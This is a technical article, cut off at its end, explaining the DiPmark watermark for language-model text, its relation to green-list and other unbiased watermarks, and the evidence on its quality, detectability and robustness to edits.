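# DiPmark: a distribution-preserving watermark for language model text

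## The green-list watermark and the bias it introduces, 2022 to 2023

DiPmark marks the text that a language model writes so that anyone with the secret key can later recognise it without access to the model or the prompt. The mark consists of slight preferences in word choice, which a detector can find only by adding them up over a whole passage. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024) described the method in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, which they first posted in October 2023 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Averaged over all possible keys, DiPmark preserves the model's word probabilities exactly, unlike the green-list watermark of January 2023, from which it descends.

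Machine text can also be recognised without a watermark. Some detectors look for statistical features in the finished text and need no help from the model's owner. But Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, point out that paraphrasing software and simple prompting tricks defeat these detectors, and that they wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often. A company could also store everything its model writes and look suspicious texts up. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, objects that such a lookup service could reveal how other people have used the model. A watermark avoids both difficulties but interferes with how the model's words are chosen.

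### Sampling, entropy and the secret key

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Zhu, Huang and Wan (2026), in *QuantileMark*, picture the draw as choosing a random point on a line from 0 to 1, where each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability and the chosen token is the one whose stretch contains the point.

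Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ *p* over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities *p*, and is roughly the number of random bits used to draw a token. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, while two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08 bits. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is nearly certain, so the entropy is close to zero. A watermark can be hidden only where the model leaves a choice open, because any departure from a certain continuation would be noticeable.

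A pseudorandom function takes the secret key and the context, meaning the last few tokens, and returns a number that nobody without the key can distinguish from a random one. The same key and context always give the same number. The generator uses this number to steer its choice of token. The detector can later recompute every number from the text and the key, without running the model.

The context length is a compromise. A short context lets an outsider work out the hidden rule by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which, but a long one makes each edit more damaging, because the edit scrambles the number at every position whose context includes the edited token. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that a prototype at OpenAI used runs of five tokens. The inventors of the green list preferred a context of two or three tokens.

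### The green list

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the pseudorandom number to make a new split of the vocabulary at every position into a green list and a red list. In what follows, each list holds half the tokens. Their simplest version forbids red tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will choose a red token about half the time, so even 16 green tokens in a row are strong evidence of the watermark. However, "Obama" after "Barack" is red for half of all keys, and the model then cannot write it.

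The version in general use is softer. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the softmax. Write *p*(*t*) for a token's original probability, *G* for the total original probability of the green tokens and *R* for that of the red ones. The new probability *p*′(*t*) is then

- for a green token: *p*′(*t*) = e^δ · *p*(*t*) / (*R* + e^δ · *G*)
- for a red token: *p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (*R* + e^δ · *G*)

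With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the probability of every green token relative to every red one by e^δ, or about 7.39. This strongly favours green tokens when many tokens are about equally likely. When one token is far more likely than the rest, it usually remains the most likely even if it is red.

Detection is a matter of counting. In *n* tokens of unmarked text one expects *n*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, and the detector reports how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

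*z* = (green tokens − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of *z* = 4, which by the normal approximation flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A 200-token text exceeds this threshold if more than 128 of its tokens are green. When they generated texts of that length with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, at δ = 2, an average of 159.5 tokens were green and 98.4% of the texts exceeded the threshold. Most of the texts that didn't had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing a memorised passage.

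### Why the probabilities do not average out

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and each key puts one on the green list and the other on the red. With δ = 2, the likely token's probability is 0.9986 under the keys that make it green and 0.9305 under the keys that make it red. Half the keys do the one and half the other, so the average is 0.965, where the model itself had 0.99. The unlikely token, meanwhile, comes up on average three and a half times as often as it should. Wu and colleagues use this pair of tokens to show that the likely one loses out for every δ above zero, and the loss grows quickly with δ:

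| δ | Likely token green | Likely token red | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9963 | 0.9733 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.9986 | 0.9305 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.4001 | 0.700 |
| red tokens forbidden | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With δ = 2, a token whose original probability is 0.99 averages only about 0.965 if it is green half the time and red half the time. Its original odds are 99 to 1. Being green multiplies them by 7.39, giving about 732 to 1, and being red divides them by 7.39, giving about 13 to 1. The two factors cancel, but the changes in probability do not, because probability cannot exceed 1 and a token at 0.99 has almost no room to rise. It gains less than 0.009 when green and loses nearly 0.06 when red. Averaging over more keys does not remove this bias, since it only gives a more exact estimate of 0.965.

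The bias disappears only when one token is certain or all tokens are equally likely. If one token is certain, δ cannot change its probability. If all tokens are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel across keys by symmetry. For example, two tokens at 0.5 move to 0.88 and 0.12 under one key, and to 0.12 and 0.88 under another.

No watermark can leave the probabilities alone under each single key, since there would then be nothing to detect. What one can ask is that the changes cancel across keys. Let θ stand for whatever the key and context fix at one position; for the green list, this is the split of the vocabulary. A watermark is unbiased, or distribution-preserving, for one token if

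E over θ of *P*′(next token | preceding text, θ) = *P*(next token | preceding text)

where *P* is the model's own probability, *P*′ the watermarked one and E the average. It is unbiased for a whole text if the same holds for every sequence of tokens:

E over θ₁ … θₙ of *P*′(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ | θ₁ … θₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ … *x*ₙ)

The first property implies the second if the θs at different positions are independent. This is because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

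The independence condition fails when a context recurs, and a watermark that is unbiased for each token can then be biased over the whole text. Suppose a model should write A or B with equal probability, and the watermark's key and the context fully determine the choice. Averaged over all keys, A and B each come up half the time, as they should. But if the same context occurs twice in one text, the same choice follows both times. The sequences AA and BB then each have probability one half, and AB never occurs, although the unmarked model would write it a quarter of the time.

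Wu and colleagues give two reasons for preserving the model's distribution. The first is that a watermark should be hard to notice, and a person who samples from the model many times can detect a shift in its probabilities. The second is that, they argue, any change to the distribution makes the output worse, and companies that run large commercial models will not accept a watermark that does this.

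"Inevitably" is a strong word, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe their watermark's effect on quality as negligible. How much a given δ reduces quality has to be measured, and later tests did find a loss at δ = 2. The argument about stealth also has a gap, because unbiasedness holds on average over keys, while a provider may well use one key for a long time. Someone who repeatedly gives the model the same prompt will then get the same θ after the same context, with the probabilities shifted the same way each time.

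### Unbiased watermarks before DiPmark

In a November 2022 lecture, before the green list was introduced, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, described a watermark that preserves the token probabilities. The model computes its next-token distribution as usual, but a pseudorandom draw replaces the random one. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) identifies the rule as exponential minimum sampling. The key and the context determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each token, and the model picks the token with the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The quantity −ln(*r*) behaves like the waiting time for a random event, and dividing it by *p* makes the event arrive at rate *p*. The probability that an event arrives first is proportional to its rate, so a token with probability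 0.99 is chosen for exactly 99% of keys.

Winning tokens tend to have a high *r*, so someone with the key can recompute the *r* values and see that they are too high for chance. A few hundred tokens were enough for the OpenAI prototype. The signal survived when a few words were inserted or deleted or sentences were reordered, but not when another model paraphrased the text. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says people found it hardest to accept that the scheme changes only how the probabilities get used.

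Whether this scheme is unbiased depends on which of the two definitions is used. Kuditipudi and colleagues deny that it is "distortion-free", their term for unbiased, because hashing the context favours certain short sequences of tokens. They report that the distortion is obvious when the model is asked to list twenty movies. Christ and colleagues, working from what Aaronson had made public, interpret the guarantee as holding only if no two outputs share a run of tokens beyond a certain length. The scheme preserves the model's distribution exactly for a single token, and both objections concern contexts that recur, as in the example of A and B.

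Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call undetectability. No efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can query the model many times with prompts of its own choosing. Averaging over keys does not guarantee this. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains that undetectability also preserves quality by any efficiently computable measure, because a measure that scored the watermarked model lower could be used to tell the two models apart.

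Their construction begins each response with ordinary random sampling and keeps a running total of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each token drawn. Once the total is high enough, the text is so unlikely to occur twice that it can serve as a seed. The key and that opening block then determine the random numbers for the tokens that follow. The detector needs the seed block intact, and Kuditipudi and colleagues note that replacing any token in it destroys the watermark in the next block. Wu and colleagues also criticize this sensitivity to edits and add that the scheme's inventors ran no experiments to show that detection works in practice.

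In July 2023, Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a scheme that doesn't use the context. The provider and the detector share a long list of random numbers, and each response uses a stretch of the list starting at a random point. A response is exactly unbiased if it is no longer than the list. To test a text, the detector searches the list for the best match, allowing for inserted and missing tokens, so one surviving stretch of watermarked text can be enough. With OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens sufficed for detection at a 1% significance level even after random edits to 40–50% of them. Low entropy made detection harder here too. With Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, only about a quarter of the responses were detectable, at a median length of around 100 tokens.

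The search time for one comparison grows with the length of the text multiplied by the length of the list, and the provider needs a longer list to cover more queries. The detector must then repeat the comparison with freshly drawn lists to measure how good a match chance alone would produce. With *T* repetitions the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*T* + 1), so reaching a *p*-value of 1 in 5,000 takes about 5,000 repetitions.

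Wu and colleagues' main objection to the scheme is that detection takes thousands of resampling steps, which makes it too slow for long texts. They also worry that security could suffer because the detector needs the distribution of the keys. Their comparison of methods also lists the scheme as lacking resilience, which is fair only if resilience means a proven guarantee, because the scheme held up well against random edits. They mention Aaronson's scheme only in passing because its details were not available to them. DiPmark keeps the green list's quick count as its detector and replaces the formula that shifts the probabilities.

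## How DiPmark marks and detects text, October 2023 to July 2024

DiPmark changes the tokens' probabilities directly, whereas the green-list watermark shifts their scores. At each position, DiPmark puts the vocabulary in a random order, removes a fixed share of probability, α, from the front of that order and adds the same share at the back. A token is as likely to be near the front as near the back, so its losses and gains cancel exactly over all keys.

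### One step of generation

To choose each token, the generator goes through five steps:

1. It hashes the secret key together with the context. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues use the last five tokens as the context, a random string of 1,024 bits as the key and the standard hash function SHA-256.
2. It uses the hash as a seed to shuffle the whole vocabulary. The resulting order is the permutation for this position.
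3. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 in the order of the permutation.
4. It erases the first α of the line and doubles the last α. The middle stays as it was. Since α is at most 0.5, the two parts never overlap.
5. It draws the next token from the new probabilities, which still add up to 1.

For example, suppose three tokens *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.4. DiPmark removes the part of the probability line from 0 to 0.4 and doubles the part from 0.6 to 1. In the order *a*-*b*-*c*, token *a* runs from 0 to 0.5, so its probability falls to 0.1. Token *b* runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Its first 0.1 is unchanged and its other 0.2 doubles, for a total of 0.5. Token *c* is entirely in the doubled part, so its probability rises to 0.4. In the reverse order, the probability of *c* falls to 0 and that of *a* rises to 0.9.

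| Token | Original | Order *a*-*b*-*c* | Order *c*-*b*-*a* | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *c* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

Wu and colleagues state the rule as a mix of two simpler ones. The α-reweighting erases the first α of the line and stretches what is left by 1/(1 − α), to bring the total back to 1. The (1 − α)-reweighting erases everything except the last α and stretches that by 1/α. DiPmark mixes the two in the proportions 1 − α and α, which cancel the stretching factors. Write *S*ᵢ for the total original probability of the first *i* tokens in the permutation. The mix is then

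*F*(*i*) = max(*S*ᵢ − α, 0) + max(*S*ᵢ − (1 − α), 0)

and the new probability of the *i*-th token is *F*(*i*) − *F*(*i* − 1). The first term starts to grow at α and the second at 1 − α. A stretch of the line before α therefore adds nothing to *F*, a stretch between α and 1 − α adds its own length, and a stretch beyond 1 − α adds twice its length. This is the same as erasing the front and doubling the back. Exchanging α and 1 − α leaves the formula unchanged, so a setting of 0.6 does exactly what 0.4 does, and values above 0.5 offer nothing new.

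### Why the changes cancel

The proof generalises the table. A point at distance *x* from the start of the line lies at distance 1 − *x* when the permutation is reversed. If one order erases the point, the other doubles it, and a point in the middle part stays there in both. The two factors are therefore 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, and add up to 2 either way. This holds for every point in a token's stretch, so the token's new probabilities under a permutation and its reverse add up to twice its original probability. Every permutation has exactly one reverse and all permutations are equally likely, so the average over all of them is the original probability. Wu and colleagues do the same pairing algebraically on *F*.

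The two simpler rules, α-reweighting and (1 − α)-reweighting, are each biased on their own. For two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and α = 0.4, the first rule gives the likely token an average probability of 0.9917, and the second gives it 0.9875. Only a mix of 0.6 of the first and 0.4 of the second gives the original 0.99. Under DiPmark, the likely token has probability 0.98 in one order and 1 in the other, so the decrease and increase of 0.01 cancel out. The green list lowers this token's probability by more than it raises it.

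### The γ-reweight

At α = 0.5 there is no middle part, so the generator erases the first half of the line and doubles the second. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*, call this rule the γ-reweight and write it as max(2*S* − 1, 0). DiPmark's formula reduces to this when both of its terms equal max(*S* − 0.5, 0). (The γ here is only a name, unrelated to the γ that sets the size of the red list.) Both papers first appeared in October 2023, and all four people who wrote the original DiPmark paper also co-wrote the other. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) treats DiPmark as an enhancement of the γ-reweight with a detector that works without the model.

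DiPmark enhances the generator by letting the provider choose α. Under any one permutation, DiPmark moves at most α of the probability, so a smaller α keeps the model closer to its own distribution at each step under the key in use. The average over keys is the same for every α. A smaller α also weakens the signal for the detector.

### Repeated contexts

The pairing argument covers only a single token. Over a whole text, a recurring context could still introduce a bias because it produces the same permutation again. Hu and colleagues suggest exposing this by asking the model for a random sequence of bits with five dots between consecutive digits. If the context is five tokens long and each dot is a token, every digit after the first has the same five dots as its context. With α = 0.4 and both digits equally likely, the same digit would then have probability 0.9 every time.

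Both watermarks prevent this with a log of the contexts already used. The generator applies the watermark when a context is new and samples from the model's ordinary distribution when the context has occurred before. DiPmark's printed algorithm works this way, but in the text of the 2024 version Wu and colleagues describe switching to another key. Either method can preserve the distribution, provided the other key is fresh. The choice matters little for detection, because a detector that uses only the first key finds no signal in a token drawn with a second one.

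The scope of the guarantee depends on how long the provider keeps the log. Hu and colleagues prove that if the log is permanent, nobody can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many responses they collect. If the provider clears the log after every response, each response is unbiased on its own, but someone who repeats a prompt can notice a shift across the responses. A permanent log needs storage that grows with the number of responses. Wu and colleagues clear the log before each batch in their experiments.

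The guarantee also assumes an ideal source of permutations. Hu and colleagues construct one by making the key a table with an independent random entry for every possible context. Such a table would be too large to store, so in practice the hash function replaces it, and unbiasedness depends on the hash values being indistinguishable from random ones.

### Counting green tokens

Only DiPmark's detector uses a green list. At each position, it recomputes the permutation from the key and the context, and counts the token as green if it is in the second half of the permutation. The setting γ, here 0.5, determines where the list of tokens is split, whereas α splits the line of probabilities. The detector works without access to the probabilities because the tokens that gain probability are at the back of the permutation, so watermarked text contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

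This makes detection fast. Wu and colleagues checked 1,000 texts in 90 seconds and estimate that the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues would need at least 10 hours. The main detector of Hu and colleagues compares each token's probability with and without the watermark, so it has to run the language model, preferably with the original prompt. In their summarisation test with the γ-reweight, the average score per token was 0.22 with the source article and 0.024 without it. A total score of 10, which guarantees a *p*-value below about 0.0005, would take roughly 45 tokens with the article and 410 without. Hu and colleagues also offer a score that needs no model, but only for a different watermark, the δ-reweight, in which the pseudorandom number directly determines the token. On machine translation, that score averaged below zero even for watermarked text.

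The strength of DiPmark's signal follows from the reweighting rule. Let *R* be the total original probability of the red tokens at a given position. The red tokens fill the line from 0 to *R*, and the green tokens fill the rest.

- If *R* is less than α, the generator erases all the red tokens and the green ones gain *R*.
- If *R* lies between α and 1 − α, the green tokens gain α.
- If *R* is more than 1 − α, the green tokens lie wholly in the doubled part and gain 1 − *R*, their own original probability.

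The gain is therefore the smallest of *R*, 1 − *R* and α. Without a watermark, the expected green share over all permutations is 0.5, so the watermark can raise it to at most 0.5 + α, or nine tokens in ten at α = 0.4. DiPmark comes close to this limit when the model has many roughly equally likely tokens, because *R* is then near 0.5 for almost every permutation.

Low entropy leaves almost no signal. If one token has probability 0.99, then *R* is either at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, and the gain is at most 0.01 for any α. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, the expected green share is 0.51. The green-list watermark with δ = 2 reaches 0.534 in the same case, but only by choosing the unlikely token too often. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) gives code generation as a common case of low entropy. An unbiased watermark also needs a choice to act on, so Hu and colleagues find it hard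 to combine their method with beam search, a deterministic procedure that looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random.

### Thresholds and false alarms

In unwatermarked text, each token should be green with probability one half, like a coin toss. Wu and colleagues use a standard bound on the chance that the green share of *n* tosses exceeds one half by *t* or more:

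Pr(green share ≥ 0.5 + *t*) ≤ exp(−*n* · KL)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a coin that lands green with probability *q* = 0.5 + *t* is from a fair one:

KL = *q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*))

This quantity is at least 2*t*², which gives the simpler bound exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this bound to 0.01 yields *t* = 1.517/√*n*. For 200 tokens, the excess must be at least 0.107, so the detector flags a text with 122 or more green tokens.

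Low-entropy text needs far more tokens to pass the threshold. With α = 0.4 and many equally likely tokens, the expected green share passes it after about 15 tokens. When the choice is between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it takes about 23,000.

Wu and colleagues prefer this bound to the *z*-test used with the green list, which approximates the number of green tokens by a normal distribution. They show that for texts of 200 tokens, the *z*-test always gives a lower *p*-value than their bound, and conclude that the approximation is unsuitable because it will flag texts that no model wrote. That doesn't follow. A bound is allowed to lie far above the true probability, so a lower value may simply be more accurate. The proper yardstick is the exact binomial probability, which a computer finds at once. For 57 green tokens in 100, the three values are:

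| Method | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| *z*-test | 0.081 |
| Exact binomial | 0.097 |
| DiPmark's bound | 0.37 |

The *z*-test gives a slightly too low false-positive probability here, while the bound is nearly four times too high. Because the bound is loose, a test based on it misses some watermarked texts. At 122 green tokens in 200, the bound is about 1% but the exact probability is about 0.1%. An exact test at the 1% level would flag a text with 117.

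Wu and colleagues also ran both tests on 500 unwatermarked texts of 260 tokens. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the *z*-test flagged 12 texts, more than twice the expected 5. DiPmark's test flagged 4, which is 0.8%, although the paper prints 0.5%. The table compares their counts at three nominal rates with the exact binomial predictions for each threshold, which assume that every token is an independent coin toss.

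| Test and nominal rate | Green tokens needed, of 260 | False alarms predicted | False alarms observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*-test, 10% | 141 | 48 | 56 |
| *z*-test, 5% | 144 | 24 | 34 |
| DiPmark, 10% | 148 | 7.5 | 13 |
| *z*-test, 1% | 149 | 5.4 | 12 |
| DiPmark, 5% | 150 | 3.9 | 10 |
| DiPmark, 1% | 155 | 0.6 | 4 |

The normal approximation cannot explain the excess. At the 1% level it raises the expected number of false alarms only from 5 to 5.4, and DiPmark's test, which doesn't use the approximation, also flags more texts than it should. The excess grows as the threshold rises, from about one sixth too many to almost seven times too many. DiPmark's test stays under its nominal rates in this table only because the bound is so loose.

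In a poetry test in the 2023 version of the paper, a stricter threshold had a guaranteed false positive rate of 0.1%, but the observed rate was 0.6%, or 3 texts in 500. If the guarantee held, three or more false positives in 500 texts would occur less than 2% of the time.

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. Real text repeats itself, so the colours of its tokens are not independent. A token has the same colour each time it follows the same context. With a context of five tokens, if a run of six tokens occurs ten times, its last token is green either all ten times or never. Repetition leaves the average share of green tokens at one half but makes extreme counts more common, which matters most at strict thresholds. The detector printed in the DiPmark paper counts every position, including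 those where the generator would have applied no watermark because the context was repeated.

Fernandez and colleagues tested the green-list detector on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten keys, which gave a million results for each context length. The *z*-test produced false alarms far more often than its nominal rate. Longer contexts, which recur less often, reduced the excess, but the *p*-values would be reliable only with contexts much longer than eight tokens. One passage full of repeated line breaks had a *p*-value of 10⁻²¹ although it carried no watermark. Replacing the *z*-test with the exact binomial test removed part of the excess. Counting each combination of context and token only once removed the rest, except when the watermark used no context.

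They did not test DiPmark, and their green list held a quarter of the vocabulary, which makes the normal approximation less accurate than it is with half. Rescoring Wu and colleagues' 500 texts with each combination counted once would show whether repetition accounts for the whole excess. Either way, an exact binomial test on distinct combinations is a simple remedy. It gives a lower threshold than DiPmark's bound for the same number of scored tokens, and it removes the dependence that undermines the bound's guarantee. A sample of 500 texts is too small to verify a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, since it should contain at most one false alarm on average. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a later watermark, reports a check on a million unwatermarked passages.

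## Tests of quality, detection and robustness, 2024 to 2026

In their ICML paper, Wu and colleagues compared DiPmark with the green-list watermark and found the two equally detectable, with no loss of text quality from DiPmark. Later studies mostly confirm the quality result, but they find the watermark harder to detect in the output of chat models and very fragile under paraphrase.

### Text quality

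Wu and colleagues used the model MBart to translate the 1,999 English sentences of a standard test set into Romanian. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale up to 100. Unmarked translations scored 21.8. DiPmark scored between 21.8 and 22.1 for values of α from 0.3 to 0.5, all within the stated error of 0.3. The green-list watermark scored 21.2 at δ = 1, 20.4 at δ = 1.5 and 19.4 at δ = 2.

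They also summarised 11,490 news articles with BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, and measured the summaries' perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5.02 for unmarked summaries, between 5.00 and 5.02 for DiPmark's, and 6.24 for the green list's at δ = 2.

Two later papers repeated the translation test. *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rival unbiased watermark. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called UWbench. Yihan Wu is the first author of both the UWbench paper and the DiPmark paper.

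| BLEU score | Unmarked | DiPmark | Green list, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 21.8 | 21.8 to 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 21.9 | 21.9 | 19.6 |
| Wu, Cui and colleagues | 20.2 | 20.3 to 20.5 | 17.9 |

If a watermark preserves the distribution of whole texts, it also preserves the average of any score computed from one text at a time. Tests that compare these averages check whether the software is correct more than whether the theorem is. Even if the provider uses only one key, the tests come close to averaging over many keys, because thousands of different contexts produce thousands of different permutations.

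A provider who answers the same prompt many times with the same key gets no such averaging. Wu, Cui and colleagues tested this case with 10 prompts and 1,000 responses to each. They compared each prompt's average score with and without the watermark, then averaged the absolute differences across prompts. In translation, the average difference was 1.66 BLEU points for DiPmark at α = 0.4, 1.52 for the green list at δ = 1.5 and 0.12 between two unmarked runs. With a single key, DiPmark thus shifted the score for a given sentence about as much as the green list did. But DiPmark's shifts should cancel out across prompts, whereas the green list mostly lowers scores. In summarisation, DiPmark's average difference in perplexity was no larger than that between unmarked runs.

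*Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) tested DiPmark on three medical language models, which completed passages, answered health questions and summarised patients' questions. Text marked with DiPmark had higher perplexity than unmarked text in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and equal perplexity in the ninth. With Meditron-7B, for example, perplexity on passage completion rose from 9.7 to 10.9 with DiPmark and to 12.6 with the green-list watermark.

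Chance would rarely produce eight rises in perplexity and no falls. But perplexity also rose on the same passages, to 26.6, under the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which is also unbiased for a single response. These rises are hard to reconcile with the mathematics of either scheme, and suggest that the marked and unmarked texts came from different sampling settings. If so, the perplexities are weak evidence about DiPmark's guarantee, although a hospital that used the same software would still get the worse text.

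Hastuti and colleagues conclude that current watermarks substantially compromise medical accuracy. They propose that this is partly because watermarks disturb highly predictable tokens, such as the names of diseases. This is a good argument against the green list, which makes an unlikely wrong name more frequent on average, but not against DiPmark, which leaves that name's average frequency unchanged. The study's human evaluation covered only the green-list watermark.

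Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) also found a small loss of quality in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between marked and unmarked continuations of web text, and counted a win only if it made the same choice with the order swapped. Unmarked text won more often, by a margin of 4.7% of all pairs for DiPmark and 11.3% for the green list at δ = 2. However, their version of DiPmark also watermarked repeated contexts, so it lacked the safeguard that makes DiPmark unbiased over a whole text.

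### Detection in unaltered text

To test detection, Wu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, prompted with news articles, to generate about 500 watermarked texts of 260 tokens for each setting. They ran DiPmark's detector on both the DiPmark and the green-list texts, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. It detected 97.9% of the DiPmark texts at α = 0.45, 97.2% of the green-list texts at δ = 1.5 and 99.8% at δ = 2, missing roughly 10, 14 and 1 out of 500. The difference between DiPmark and the green-list watermark at δ = 1.5 is too small to matter, and Wu and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

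That equivalence did not hold in UWbench. Wu, Cui and colleagues tested texts of about 500 tokens and averaged the results over three newer chat models and several sets of prompts. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 74% of DiPmark texts at α = 0.4, compared with 79% of green-list texts at δ = 1 and 91% at δ = 1.5. Raising α to its maximum of 0.5 increased DiPmark's detection rate only to 76%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, gives the same order (0.956 for DiPmark at α = 0.4, 0.962 for the green list at δ = 1 and 0.987 at δ = 1.5), so different thresholds do not explain the gap.

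Entropy offers an explanation. The formulas for the two watermarks give the following expected shares of green tokens, where the two-token cases assume that one token is green and the other red:

| Model's probabilities | DiPmark, α = 0.45 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many equally likely tokens | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Two tokens, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
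| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.534 |

DiPmark is stronger than a watermark with δ = 2 when the model has many plausible next tokens, and slightly weaker than one with δ = 1 when the model has almost no choice. No single δ matches DiPmark across this range, so the result of a comparison depends on the mix of easy and hard predictions in the test texts.

The medical tests fit this pattern. Hastuti and colleagues set a detection threshold that no unmarked text exceeded. On passages of about 200 tokens, they detected 99% of DiPmark texts from Meditron-7B but 29% from MedLlama-8B, whose unmarked text had less than half the perplexity of Meditron's. They detected 89% of the MedLlama texts marked with the green list. On summaries shorter than 100 tokens, the detection rate was 9% or less for DiPmark with every model, and between 9% and 57% for the green list.

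Wu and colleagues also tested DiPmark on GPT-4, using 100 fiction prompts and generating 200 tokens for each. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they set the rest to zero. They then applied DiPmark at α = 0.45, drew a token, added it to the prompt and queried the model again. They detected the watermark in 97 of the 100 texts at a false positive rate below 1%.

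Because of the truncation, DiPmark preserves the truncated and rescaled probabilities on average, not GPT-4's own. For example, if the top five tokens have a total probability of 0.9, rescaling them to a total of 1 raises a token at 0.45 to 0.5, and every other token becomes impossible. OpenAI could avoid the problem by applying the watermark inside its own system, where it has the full distribution. The case study is evidence that the mark is detectable in fiction from a large commercial model, but it does not show how well DiPmark preserves GPT-4's quality.

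DiPmark's detector is about as fast as the green list's. When Wu and colleagues ran detection on 1,000 texts, DiPmark took 90 seconds and the green list 92, while the method of Hu and colleagues took 412 seconds and that of Kuditipudi and colleagues took 12 hours. DiPmark also adds little time to generation. Schäfer and colleagues measured 3.91 seconds for a 200-token text with DiPmark and 3.79 seconds without a watermark.

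### How many edits the mark must survive

Replacing one token in a marked text can change that token from green to red. It can also change the next *a* tokens, where *a* is the context length, because the edited token is part of their contexts. One edit can therefore remove at most *a* + 1 green tokens from the count.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, which they call the certified radius. Let a text have *n* tokens and a green share of 0.5 + Φ, and let the detector require a share of 0.5 + *t*. If someone edits a fraction ε of the tokens, at least (0.5 + Φ)*n* − (*a* + 1)ε*n* green tokens remain. Insertions can also lengthen the text to at most (1 + ε)*n* tokens, which dilutes the green share. The detector is certain to recognise the text if

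(0.5 + Φ − (*a* + 1)ε) / (1 + ε) ≥ 0.5 + *t*

Solving for ε gives the certified radius:

ε₀ = (Φ − *t*) / (*a* + 1.5 + *t*)

For 260 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, *t* is 0.094. A text with a green excess Φ of 0.35 has a radius of 9.9% (25 edits) if the context is one token long, and 3.9% (10 edits) if it is five tokens long. If all edits are replacements, the length stays the same and the radii rise to 12.8% and 4.3%.

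These limits assume that every edit does the greatest possible damage. Random replacements do less, because a disturbed token still has an even chance of being green. If each token is replaced with probability ε, a token keeps its signal only if it and its context are unchanged, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^(*a* + 1). With 10% of tokens replaced, an average of 81% of the original excess of green tokens remains for a one-token context and 53% for a five-token context.

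In the ICML robustness tests, Wu and colleagues used a one-token context instead of their usual five. A single token recurs constantly in ordinary prose, so the generator must either leave many positions unmarked or give up unbiasedness over the whole text. The results are therefore not evidence that the watermark would be equally robust with a five-token context.

With the same context length, green excess and threshold, DiPmark and the green-list watermark have the same certified radius. The argument about *a* + 1 lost tokens uses nothing specific to DiPmark, and Wu, Cui and colleagues state it for any detector that adds up bounded scores for each token. In a table comparing the methods, Wu and colleagues nevertheless list DiPmark as resilient and the green-list watermark as not resilient, on the grounds that the *z*-test does not guarantee the false positive rate. But anyone can replace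 the test without changing the watermark, as Wu and colleagues did when they used DiPmark's detector on green-list texts.

### Random edits

The ICML measurements also treat the two watermarks as near equals. Wu and colleagues altered 10, 20 or 30% of the tokens in LLaMA-2 texts of 260 tokens and computed the AUC:

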